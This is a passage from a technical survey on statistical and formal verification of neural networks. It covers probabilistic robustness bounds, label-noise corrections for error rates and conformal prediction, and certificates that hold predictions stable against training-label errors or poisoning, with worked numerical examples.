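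*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling only to decide where to split the input space. The method runs the network on random inputs, favours those close to the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree splits the input space into boxes, called hulls, that tend to lie on one side of the boundary. A verifier then classifies each hull as safe, unsafe or undecided, and the method next splits the undecided hull with the highest probability. An unlucky sample leads to poor splits but can't produce a false bound.

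On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the resulting ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. ProbStar, an earlier method, produced ranges of 4.6 to 12.0 points in 145 to 747 seconds. A basic branch-and-bound method failed to finish within two hours on any of the networks, but it always halved the longest side of a box instead of using the better splitting rules that Boetius and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also tuned their method on one of the nine networks.

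Even the narrowest range, 98.47% to 100% safe, is too wide to show whether the failure rate is below 0.1%. A sample of 2,995 inputs with no failures would support a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. On a rocket-landing controller with nine input variables, the ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide, and the widest are of little use.

Mangal and colleagues also propose combining proof with sampling. A verifier finds a region that contains every possible failure, and the engineer then samples only inside it. Suppose a random input has a 0.1% chance of falling in the region, and 2,995 inputs drawn at random from the region all pass. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of inputs in the region fail, so the overall failure rate is at most one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 3 million passes to support the same claim. Mangal and colleagues had not yet tested their algorithm when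 they described it, and its benefit depends on finding a small enough region.

### When the distribution itself is uncertain

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, bound the failure rate for a whole set of distributions at once. They use duality, which replaces a difficult maximisation with an upper bound that is easier to calculate. In the simplest case, let c(x) be 1 where the property fails and 0 elsewhere. For any function λ,

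P(failure) ≤ max over x of (c(x) − λ(x)) + max over the distributions of E[λ(X)]

where E is the average. This holds because c(x) is never larger than λ(x) plus the first maximum.

Suppose a sensor error has mean zero and variance at most 0.01, but its distribution is otherwise unknown. The property fails when the error is at least 0.5 in either direction. With λ(x) = 4x², the first maximum is zero, since 4x² is at least 1 wherever the property fails. The second is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the failure rate is at most 4% for every distribution in the set. The bound would still be valid with a poorly chosen λ, but it would be looser.

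Berrada and colleagues use one such function per layer of a network, which also lets them handle networks with random weights. They raised the certified accuracy of a Bayesian network that classifies MNIST digits from 60.2% to 74.6%. They also tested whether a dropout network was less confident on unfamiliar images, measured by the chance that its confidence is higher for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one. The proved lower bound on this chance rose from 0% to 29%. Guessing would score 50%, so the improved bound still doesn't show that the network can distinguish the two.

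### One sample for every radius

The formula for n applies to a single property fixed in advance. For ten properties, the engineer can replace α with α/10, which raises n from 2,995 to 5,296. But an engineer who chooses the radius after seeing the results is in effect testing infinitely many properties.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, solve this problem for local robustness. For each sampled input, they record the radius ρ within which the prediction is stable and the probability t that the network gives its own prediction. Suppose no sampled input has a score of at least t and a radius below ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling,

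P(radius below ρ, given a score of at least t) < ε / p_min

where p_min is a lower bound on the share of inputs that score at least t. The result holds for every radius at once, and for every score up to a limit set by the sample. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of inputs or classes, because the argument uses only two numbers per input, the radius and the score.

With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the method needs 989,534 samples and limits the failure rate among high-scoring inputs to 1%. About 53,000 would be enough for one radius and one score fixed in advance, so being able to choose them later requires nearly 19 times as many samples.

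Blohm and colleagues tested 40 image classifiers with up to 9.5 million parameters, and the test data agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs. The other 19 runs (8%) are well above the 1% that δ allows, although some may reflect chance variation in the test data. Blohm and colleagues trace many of the 19 to particular splits of the data. They sampled by adding noise to existing images, and the resulting samples may not match the true distribution. If the two distributions differ by Λ, the limit becomes (ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ), so a Λ of only 0.001 raises it from 1% to about 12%.

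In 150 of the runs, the radius was measured with an attack, which can miss a closer counterexample, so these runs limit only how often the attack succeeds within a given radius. The other 80 runs used a verifier, which gives a safe lower bound on the radius. Each of these 80 runs used 31,635 samples and supported a weaker limit of 5%.

### Which claim to make

If someone may search for failures, or if a single failure is unacceptable, the property has to hold for all inputs in the region. If the verifier can't prove that it does, passing tests on sampled inputs is not enough, and the team needs a network that is easier to verify or a safeguard outside the network.

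If inputs arise by chance and the system can tolerate occasional failures, a claim about most inputs is enough. The team should derive κ from the application before sampling. A system that makes a million decisions a year and can tolerate one failure a year needs κ = 0.000001. If the team can't collect the 3 million samples this requires, it should report the weaker claim that its sample supports.

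A claim about most points near each input suits random disturbances such as sensor noise. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) considers worst-case robustness often too strict for such disturbances. For images, as the limits from Bayes error showed, a claim about most points guarantees almost nothing about the worst case. Testing the claim also requires enough noisy copies of each input. If a team adds noise once to each of many inputs and 0.1% fail, the network may fail occasionally on every input or always on 0.1% of them. Testing 2,995 inputs with 2,995 noisy copies each takes about 9 million runs. If no run fails, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.89% of inputs are each stable under at least 99.9% of the noise.

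## Correcting for errors in test and calibration labels

Those sample sizes assume that the team can tell whether the network passed each test. When a property requires correct answers, the team usually compares the network's output with a label. Because some labels are wrong, the share of mismatches may be higher or lower than the network's true error rate.

### Bounds that hold wherever the errors are

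Let d be the share of test inputs on which the network and the label disagree, η the share of labels that are wrong, and e the network's true error rate. If the network is wrong about an input, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too, so e ≤ d + η. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so d ≤ e + η. Where the label is wrong, either the network disagrees with it or the network is wrong as well, so η ≤ d + e. Together, these give

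|d − η| ≤ e ≤ min(1, d + η)

If 300 of 10,000 test labels are wrong and the network disagrees with 400 of the labels, then η = 3%, d = 4%, and the true error rate is between 1% and 7%. It is 1% if all 300 wrong labels are among the disagreements and the network is right each time, which leaves 100 real mistakes. It is 7% if the network repeats all 300 wrong labels, since it is then also wrong in all 400 disagreements.

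A team that knows η only from an audit should use the upper confidence bound on η. The earlier audit of 500 labels gave an upper bound of 3.37%, which widens the range to 0.63%–7.37%. If the test set is a sample, d needs a confidence interval too.

The same argument works for certified accuracy. Suppose a verifier proves the prediction stable for 70% of test inputs, and the prediction is both provably stable and matches the label for 68% of all test inputs. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the network is both right and provably stable on at least 65% of inputs. The upper limit is 70% rather than 71%, because the verifier proved stability for only 70%.

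### What independence adds

With two classes, the network and the label disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If b is the share of inputs on which both are wrong, then

d = e + η − 2b

Now assume that every label has the same chance η of being flipped, whether or not the network is right about the input. Then b = e · η, and solving for e gives

e = (d − η) / (1 − 2η)

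For d = 4% and η = 3%, the corrected error rate is 0.01 / 0.94 = 1.06%, near the bottom of the 1% to 7% range that is possible without the assumption. The assumption gives a single figure because it fixes b at about 0.03%, or three inputs in 10,000. If the network instead repeats a third of the annotators' mistakes, b is 1% and the true error rate is 3%, almost three times the corrected figure.

The independence assumption can also fail without copying, because some inputs are hard for both the labelers and the network. Suppose all the mistakes fall on a difficult tenth of the images, where 30% of labels are wrong and the network disagrees with 40% of them. If the mistakes are independent within that tenth, the network's error rate there is (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) = 25%, or 2.5% overall. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) expresses this effect through the covariance between the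 noise rate and the classifier's accuracy, a term the correction leaves out.

The formula is also sensitive to η. If only 2% of labels are wrong, the corrected error rate is 2.08%, about twice the figure for 3%. Overestimating η makes the network look better than it is, so the upper confidence bound on η is unsafe here, although it is the safe choice for the range. If η is larger than d, the result is negative and the assumption must be false. A network that disagrees with only 2% of labels when 3% are wrong must repeat the annotators' mistakes on at least 1% of inputs.

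Having more classes changes the corrected figure little if wrong labels are spread evenly over them. With ten classes, it is 1.03%. For uneven mistakes, *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) combines the annotators' confusion matrix with the network's. It also proves that a perfect classifier still gets the highest expected score on noisy labels if the noise depends only on the true class and annotators give each class its correct label more often than any particular wrong one. If the noise depends on more than the true class, a network that copies the annotators' mistakes can outscore a perfect one.

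### Checking agreements as well as disagreements

A team can narrow the range by asking experts to review the disagreements. Suppose they review all 400 and find that the label is wrong in 200 and the network is wrong in the other 200. The team corrects those labels and reports an error rate of 2%. But 300 labels were wrong in total, so the other 100 are among the 9,600 inputs on which the network and the label agree. The network is also wrong on those 100, so its true error rate is 3%.

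Reviewing only the examples where the network and the label disagree can lower the measured error rate but never raise it. It also favours networks that have learned the annotators' habits, because nobody reviews the mistakes that network and annotators share.

Medical researchers know the problem from evaluating new diagnostic tests against imperfect older ones. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, calls the practice discrepancy analysis and reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* makes better use of such checks. It investigated conflicting results with further tests but didn't use the findings to recalculate the panel's performance.

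To estimate the true error rate, the team has to sample the agreements too:

1. Divide the test set into disagreements and agreements, and fix the number of checks in each group.
2. Mix the chosen inputs together and have experts label them without seeing the recorded label or the network's answer.
3. Find the share of network errors among the checked disagreements, p_D, and among the checked agreements, p_A.
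4. Compute e = d · p_D + (1 − d) · p_A, and replace p_A with its upper confidence bound to get a limit on e. If the team checked only a sample of the disagreements, p_D needs a bound too.

In the example, checking 1,000 of the 9,600 agreements would reveal about ten shared mistakes, so the estimated error rate is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 2.96%. The 95% upper bound on p_A is 1.69%, which limits the error rate to about 3.6%, compared with 7% before the review. A plain random sample of 1,400 inputs would give a limit of about 3.9%, so dividing the test set saves little work. The main advantage of dividing it is that the team also corrects every wrong label among the disagreements.

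Like any audit, this plan misses mistakes that the experts share with the original annotators.

### How conformal prediction works

Wrong labels also affect calibration. In conformal prediction, engineers use labelled data kept out of training to turn a network's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability. Such a set could supply the admissible labels for a property. The usual procedure has four steps:

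1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the label y fits the input x badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the recorded label for each of n calibration inputs.
3. Set the threshold q to the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, let C(x) contain every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

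With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives an image probabilities of 0.55 for 1, 0.40 for 7 and 0.05 for 9, the set is {1, 7}.

If the calibration inputs and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution, and the labels are right, then

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

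where Y is the true label of the new input X. This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee holds because the new input's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. It holds even for a poor network, which merely gets larger sets. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, and coverage may be much lower for a rare class.

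### What wrong calibration labels do to coverage

If calibration labels are noisy, the procedure guarantees only that the set contains the label an annotator would record. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the guarantee extends to the true label if, for every t,

P(s(X, Ỹ) ≤ t) ≤ P(s(X, Y) ≤ t)

where Ỹ is the recorded label. In other words, label errors must tend to raise the scores.

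Random mistakes in the calibration labels usually raise the threshold and enlarge the prediction sets. Suppose five of the 99 calibration labels are wrong, and their scores rise from low values to almost 1. The 90th smallest score is now the former 95th. If that score is 0.85, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.85, labels with a probability as low as 0.15 enter the sets, and coverage of the true label rises to about 95%.

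Einbinder and colleagues tested several kinds of error with a target of 90%:

| Error in the labels | Coverage of the true answer |
|---|---|
| One annotator's labels for CIFAR-10 images, about 5% of them wrong | About 93% |
| 5% random flips, artificial data, ideal classifier | About 94% |
| 5% confusions between classes, artificial data | Above 90% |
| Rarest classes recorded as the most common, artificial data | Below 90% |
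| Measurement errors equally likely in either direction | Above 90% |
| Measurement errors always upwards | Below 90% |
| Measurements pulled towards the average | Below 90% |

In the first row, the true answer is the majority vote of about 50 people. Larger sets produced the extra coverage. For example, an image of a car got the set {car, ship, cat} instead of {car}.

Coverage falls when label errors make the network look more accurate than it is. Suppose 10% of scans show tumours, annotators label half of those scans as normal, and the network has learned to make the same mistakes. The label "normal" then gets a low score on the mislabelled scans, so the calibration data show no problem, even though the prediction sets for these scans contain only "normal". Overall coverage can drop to 85%, and the prediction set includes "tumour" for at most half of the scans that show one.

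The experiment with upward measurement errors supports this explanation. When Einbinder and colleagues trained the model on clean data and left only the calibration labels biased, coverage no longer fell below the target. The low coverage came from using labels with the same bias for both training and calibration.

An earlier version of the work, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), concluded that correction is unnecessary except for pathological data or noise. This is too optimistic, since the paper notes that recording rare abnormal cases as normal is not uncommon in medicine. The 2024 version limits this conclusion to errors that make labels more variable.

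Evidence from real labels also depends on which labels are taken as the truth. Einbinder and colleagues had individual annotators list the objects in 117 COCO images, and the annotators missed or wrongly added about 1.75 objects per image on average. The researchers used 105 of these images to set a limit on the share of objects the network missed, and the limit held on 40,000 other images. But they took COCO's own labels as the truth, so the test can't detect mistakes that the network shares with COCO's annotators. Penquitt and colleagues found 13.1% of objects missing from COCO's labels.

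### When larger sets are not safer

When the sets supply admissible labels, extra labels are safe only for the strict property, so coverage above the target is not always safe, though researchers often call it "conservative". For example, an engineer who puts {car, ship, cat} into a lenient property may prove the property for a network that classifies a car as a cat.

Prediction sets can also become too large to be useful. If 15% of labels are wrong, sets that contain only the true label cover 85% of the recorded labels. To reach 90% coverage, the sets must also include a third of the wrong recorded labels, since 0.85 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.90. If those wrong labels are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the average set has more than 300 labels. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) develops a correction for tasks with many classes.

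### Correcting the threshold

One correction needs no assumption about which labels are wrong. If a share η of labels is wrong, coverage of the true labels and coverage of the recorded labels differ by at most η, for the same reason as in the bound on the error rate. Calibrating with α − η instead of α guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for the true label. With η at most 3.37%, a team that wants 90% coverage would calibrate for 93.37%. The correction works only if η is smaller than α, and it makes the prediction sets even larger.

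To make sets smaller, a correction has to use the pattern of errors. Suppose annotators replace a share ε of labels with one drawn at random from all K classes, which may happen to be the right one. Let F(t) be the probability that the true label's score is at most t, F̃(t) the same for the recorded label, and G(t) the same for a random label. Then

F̃(t) = (1 − ε) · F(t) + ε · G(t)

so F(t) = (F̃(t) − ε · G(t)) / (1 − ε)

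The team can estimate F̃(t) from the calibration data. It can compute G(t) without labels, because G(t) is the average set size at threshold t divided by K. With ten classes, ε = 5% and an average of 1.2 labels per set, G(t) is 0.12. A threshold that covers 86.1% of recorded labels therefore covers (0.861 − 0.006) / 0.95 = 90% of true ones. The team can use this lower threshold, with a margin for sampling error, to get smaller sets.

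*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to more general errors. The method estimates the gap between coverage of the true labels and coverage of the recorded labels, which can be positive or negative, and adjusts the threshold to remove it. According to Einbinder and colleagues, the underlying theory requires no assumptions about how labels go wrong, but a practical version requires some mild assumptions. In experiments, coverage exceeded the target by less with the corrected sets than with uncorrected ones.

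Later work reports similar gains. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that noisy calibration labels enlarged the prediction sets and pushed coverage above 90% on four datasets. Its method adds a margin for sampling error that depends on the number of calibration inputs and classes. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) corrects the calibration labels instead of the threshold. With 500 to 9,500 calibration inputs, the corrected labels always gave smaller sets than the noisy labels, and coverage stayed above 90%.

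The accuracy of these corrections depends on the assumed error model. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) uses an assumed noise level to correct intervals for measurements. With the right level, the intervals were almost as narrow as those from clean labels. Assuming too little noise left them too wide, while assuming too much made them too narrow and pushed coverage below the target. When the noise level is uncertain, a low estimate is therefore safer if the correction shrinks sets, and a high estimate is safer if it enlarges them. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) updates the threshold as new data arrive and removes the coverage gap, but only for uniform noise at a known rate.

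### Scoring a network when experts disagree

So far, each input has had one true label that annotators could miss. When an input is ambiguous, voting produces a single label but doesn't remove the ambiguity. If experts give a patient a 60% chance of having one disease and a 40% chance of having another, calibration on voted labels counts a prediction set containing only the first disease as correct. The resulting guarantee covers the voted label, but the patient may still have the second disease.

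In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) measured how much such votes affect test results. Their data cover 419 skin conditions. Dermatologists looked at photographs of each case and ranked the conditions they thought possible, with ties allowed. The standard way to combine the rankings gives each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, with tied conditions sharing a weight. The condition with the highest total becomes the label.

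In one case, six experts gave these answers:

| Expert | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical nevus | |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Melanocytic nevus, melanoma, bruising (tied) | |
| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma, skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic nevus |

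Hemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, gets 33% of the total weight, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 27%. The recorded label is therefore "hemangioma", although five experts listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with many plausible ones. They draw 1,000 alternative sets of probabilities that fit the experts' answers, take the most likely condition from each as the label, and average the network's score over these labels. A reliability setting controls how widely the alternatives vary, and setting it to complete trust in the experts gives the standard score.

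For the case above, they compared two networks that each list three conditions. Both lists include hemangioma, so both networks are correct by the vote, but only the second list includes melanoma. Under one statistical model of the rankings, the first network's list contained the most likely condition in 70% of the alternatives, and the second network's list did in all of them. Under another model, the figures were 52% and 99%.

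In at least a quarter of the cases Stutz and colleagues studied, the most likely condition often changed between alternative labels. The share of cases in which a network's three answers included the most likely condition varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which labels they used. The standard score was typically too high. When they also required the network to find the second and third most likely conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the networks changed.

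The statistical models behind these adjusted scores treat the experts as independent, so a mistake they all share still counts as the truth. The scores also depend on the reliability setting, which can't be determined with certainty from the data, and Stutz and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of settings. In an informal review of the most uncertain cases, two dermatologists attributed only a few disagreements to annotators' mistakes and most to missing information or inconclusive photographs, which adding annotators would not fix.

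Ambiguous cases can also hide differences between a network and an expert. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) grouped cases by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. In one of its two datasets, when all three agreed, the AI system included the right condition in its top three answers in 82% of cases, compared with 92% for dermatologists. When only two agreed, both scored 75%, and when all three disagreed, the system scored 63% and dermatologists 62%. The system matched the dermatologists only where the panel was split, so a team should report results for clear and disputed cases separately.

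## Proving that a prediction survives errors in the training labels

Wrong training labels can also change the weights a network learns, and a proof about those weights doesn't show whether training on correct labels would have led to the same answer. Researchers address this with certificates that cover a set of possible training labels instead of a set of inputs.

Let A be the training procedure, X the training inputs, y their recorded labels and x a new input. The set M contains every list of labels that the label error model allows, such as the M(k, Δ, φ) of Meyer and colleagues. The certificate states that

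for all y′ in M: A(X, y′) and A(X, y) give x the same class

If the true labels are in M, a network trained on them would make the same prediction for x. When the output is a measurement, the two predictions only have to be within a chosen distance ε of each other. Training must be deterministic, with a fixed random seed, or the prediction could change even when the labels don't.

Much of this research comes from computer security, where an attacker "poisons" a correct dataset by changing up to r labels. The same proofs also cover accidental errors. If at most r recorded labels are wrong, correcting them takes at most r changes, so a proof that covers every way of changing up to r recorded labels also covers the true labels.

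Retraining on every possible correction of the labels is infeasible, because there are about 2.74 × 10³³ ways to choose which ten of 10,000 labels to change. A certificate therefore has to rely on how the training procedure uses the labels.

### Linear models

For linear regression, Meyer and colleagues found an exact solution. The weights that fit the data best are θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the prediction for x is

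θᵀx = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + z_n y_n, with z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The numbers z_i depend only on the inputs. Each label therefore has a fixed influence on the prediction, whatever the other labels are.

Suppose a company has four employees with 0, 1, 2 and 3 years of experience, who earn $50,000, $54,000, $56,000 and $60,000. A straight line fitted to these salaries gives the following prediction, in thousands of dollars, for someone with 4 years:

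−0.5 × 50 + 0 × 54 + 0.5 × 56 + 1 × 60 = 63

Now suppose that one of the four salaries may be too low by up to $10,000. Raising the last salary by $10,000 increases the prediction the most, to $73,000. Raising the first by the same amount makes the line flatter, which lowers the prediction to $58,000. The prediction therefore lies between $58,000 and $73,000, whichever salary is wrong.

The general algorithm works in the same way:

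1. Compute z for the input x.
2. For each label that φ allows to be wrong, find the largest rise in the prediction that an error could cause. This is z_i · δ_i^u if z_i is positive and z_i · δ_i^l if it is negative.
3. Add the k largest rises to the prediction to get its upper limit.
4. Do the same with the largest falls to get the lower limit.

Because the influences are additive, no other choice of k labels can move the prediction further. With two classes, labelled −1 and 1, the sign of the prediction gives the class, so the certificate holds if the range doesn't include zero. For 100 people in a census dataset, this method took 2.5 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser took more than eight minutes.

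The algorithm also identifies the labels most worth rechecking. If the company confirms the last salary in the example, the upper limit drops from $73,000 to $68,000.

The exact method repeats this work for every new input, so Meyer and colleagues also compute a box that contains all the weights the model could have learned. They find the lowest and highest value of each weight with the same algorithm, then use interval arithmetic to bound the prediction for any input. In the salary example, the line's starting value lies between 48.2 and 57.2, and its slope between 0.2 and 6.2. The box therefore allows predictions from 48.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 49 to 57.2 + 4 × 6.2 = 82, which is much wider than 58 to 73. The range is wider because the box allows the highest starting value and the highest slope together. The first requires an error in the first salary and the second an error in the last, but only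 one salary can be wrong.

### How many predictions are stable

Meyer and colleagues applied the exact method to three prediction tasks: whether a person in Wisconsin earned more than $50,000, whether a lender approved a mortgage, and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7. For different limits on the share of wrong training labels, the table gives the share of test predictions that could not change.

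| Task | Accuracy | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76.5% | 91.1% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Mortgages | 61.9% | 93.9% | 61.3% | 33.7% | 0.4% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 98.9% | 98.3% | 84.4% | 60.8% | 13.1% |

Error rates of several percent are common in real datasets, and at those rates few of these predictions are certain to be stable. The method is exact, so for each of the others, some permitted list of labels would reverse the prediction.

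A condition φ that limits which labels may be wrong can make many more predictions stable. When up to 12% of the income labels may be wrong anywhere, no prediction is stable. If only white people recorded as high earners may have wrong labels, more than 60% are stable. If only Black people recorded as low earners may have them, over 95% are stable, mainly because the data include few Black people. As with the two accounts of the pay gap, the labels alone don't show which condition is right, and the choice affects groups differently. Restricting errors to one group usually stabilised predictions more for the other group.

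The size of the errors matters too. In a version of the task that predicts a person's exact income, Meyer and colleagues counted a prediction as stable if label errors could not move it by more than $2,000. When 1% of labels could be off by up to $4,000 in either direction, 91.2% of predictions were stable. With errors of up to $10,000, 69.6% were stable, and when 2% of labels could be off by that much, 3.6% were.

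The method can also handle the last layer of a neural network if that layer is linear and the earlier layers are fixed. The earlier layers must have been trained without the doubtful labels, because otherwise correcting a label would also change the inputs to the last layer.

### Bounding every step of training

When labels affect all the layers, there is no simple formula for the final weights. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead follow the training process and bound every weight after each step. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. For each batch, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the average error changes with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The method replaces each weight with an interval:

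1. Start with the known initial weights, so each interval has zero width.
2. For each example in the batch, use interval arithmetic to bound the network's output and the gradient.
3. For each weight, find the n examples whose labels could change the average gradient most, and widen its bounds to allow for those changes.
4. Update both ends of each weight's interval and go on to the next batch.

At the end of training, the intervals contain the weights of every network the permitted labels could have produced. A prediction is stable if the lowest possible score of its class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. When the labels are measurements, each can have its own interval. The certificate applies only if the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size stay the same.

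The method's weakness is that the intervals can grow much faster than the real differences between networks. Suppose a model f(x) = wx starts with w = 0 and learns from four examples that all have x = 1 and the label 1, but one of the labels may really be −1. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, each training step changes w to w − 0.2 · (w − m), where m, the average label, is 1 if all the labels are right and 0.5 if one is wrong.

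After one step, w is 0.2 or 0.1, so the interval is [0.1, 0.2]. After two steps, w is 0.36 or 0.18, but the computed interval is [0.16, 0.38]. Its lower end comes from adding the smallest possible increase to the smallest weight, although that increase occurs only when the weight is large. This mismatch compounds, and after 20 steps the interval is 18.7 wide, while the two possible weights differ by 0.49.

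The bounds are also looser for networks with many weights, because step 3 picks the worst n labels separately for each weight, although in reality the same n labels would be wrong for all of them. The method also allows n wrong labels in every batch, because it doesn't track how many errors occurred in earlier batches. Its guarantee still covers only n errors in the whole dataset, since all of them might fall in one batch. For errors spread at random across batches, Sosnin and colleagues suggest bounding the number in each batch statistically, which makes the certificate probabilistic.

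An exact calculation can give much narrower intervals than interval arithmetic. For a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, Sosnin and colleagues expressed all of training as one optimisation problem and allowed one label to be flipped. The widths of the ten exact intervals added up to 15.3, compared with 339.7 for interval arithmetic. The exact calculation took 54 minutes instead of two seconds and would be far too slow for an ordinary network.

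The interval method works best with large batches, few passes through the data and few layers to train. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues took a network that detected abnormal retinal scans and retrained only its last layer to cover a new kind of abnormality. Each batch had 6,000 scans, and half of them showed the new kind. Up to about 600 labels per batch could be wrong before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network. Tasks with many classes are harder, because the usual error measure for them has loose interval bounds.

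### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed another approach, which changes the training procedure so that each label can affect only a small part of the result. Their method divides the training set into N parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The division must not depend on the labels, or one changed label might move many examples to different parts.

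Suppose 100 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an image, with 60 votes for "cat", 35 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. A wrong label can change only one vote. At worst, it moves a vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead by two. After 12 such errors "cat" still wins by 48 to 47, so the prediction survives any 12 wrong labels. A thirteenth could change the prediction to "dog".

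Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, give the general rule. If the winning class c has n_c votes, the number of errors it is certain to survive is

r = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t_c′ is 1 if class c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. The proof makes no assumption about the classifiers except that training is deterministic, so they can be networks of any design.

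On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers gave a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 wrong labels, or 0.8% of the training set. Each classifier learned from only 50 labelled images, which was feasible because another network had already learned useful features from all the images without using their labels.

Even a unanimous vote of N classifiers can be guaranteed against at most N/2 label errors, so a larger error budget requires more classifiers, each trained on fewer labels. The earlier audit gave a budget of 1,685 wrong labels out of 50,000. Guaranteeing a prediction against that many errors would take at least 3,370 classifiers, each trained on about 15 labels, and they would all have to agree.

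Voting loses accuracy sooner when labels are scarce. Gosch and colleagues tried it on Cora-ML, a collection of research papers linked by citations. With 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single network. They improved the results by having each classifier generate extra labels from the few in its own part. A wrong label can then produce more wrong labels, but these stay within one part and affect only one vote.

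On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues found that voting among an ensemble of 3,000 networks gave stronger guarantees than their own method, Abstract Gradient Training, in every case they tested. However, the ensemble took about 20 hours to train and certify, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

### Very wide networks

The voting rule assumes that one wrong label can always change a classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. A better count requires knowing how many label changes each classifier can withstand. Researchers can calculate this for extremely wide networks because they behave like simpler models.

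As the layers of a network get wider, each weight needs to change less during training, and the network's output becomes almost a linear function of those changes. In the limit of infinite width, training gives the same result as a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between the new input and each training input. The similarity Q(x, x_i), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how far weight changes that affect the output for one input also affect it for the other. For two classes and one common training loss, the equivalent model is a support vector machine, and the prediction is the sign of

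α₁y₁Q(x, x₁) + … + α_n y_n Q(x, x_n)

The weights α_i lie between 0 and a limit C that the engineer chooses. In general they depend on the labels, so changing one label can change them all. LabelCert, which Sabanayagam and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this into account and gives an exact answer, but it handles only a few hundred training examples.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a way around the difficulty. Training the support vector machine means minimising

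−Σ_i α_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j Q(x_i, x_j)

If α_i increases, this expression changes at a rate of at most C · Σ_j |Q(x_i, x_j)| − 1. When C is small enough that this bound is zero or negative for every i, increasing α_i never increases the expression, so every α_i can equal C at the minimum, whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a sum of the labels with fixed weights, as in linear regression.

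The ScaLabelCert method counts how many training labels would have to be flipped to change the prediction. Suppose five labels contribute 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2 in favour of the predicted class, for a total of 1.2. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the first one lowers the total by 0.8, to 0.4, and the prediction stays the same. Flipping the second as well makes the total negative, at −0.4, and the prediction changes. No single flip can change the prediction, because one flip lowers the total by at most 0.8. The prediction therefore survives any one wrong label, but two can change it.

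Starting with the largest contributions is always the best way to change the prediction, so the count is exact. Computing it requires little more than sorting the contributions, and a similar procedure works for several classes.

On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert could certify some correct predictions with up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set. The voting ensemble certified none beyond 500. But even 1,000 is well short of the 1,685 in the earlier example.

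A companion method, EnsembleCert, uses these counts to improve the voting certificate. Suppose 11 classifiers choose between two classes and vote 7 to 4. The ordinary rule guarantees that the result survives one wrong label, since two changed votes would make it 5 to 6. If changing any one of the seven votes takes at least 20 wrong labels, reversing the result takes at least 40, so the result survives 39.

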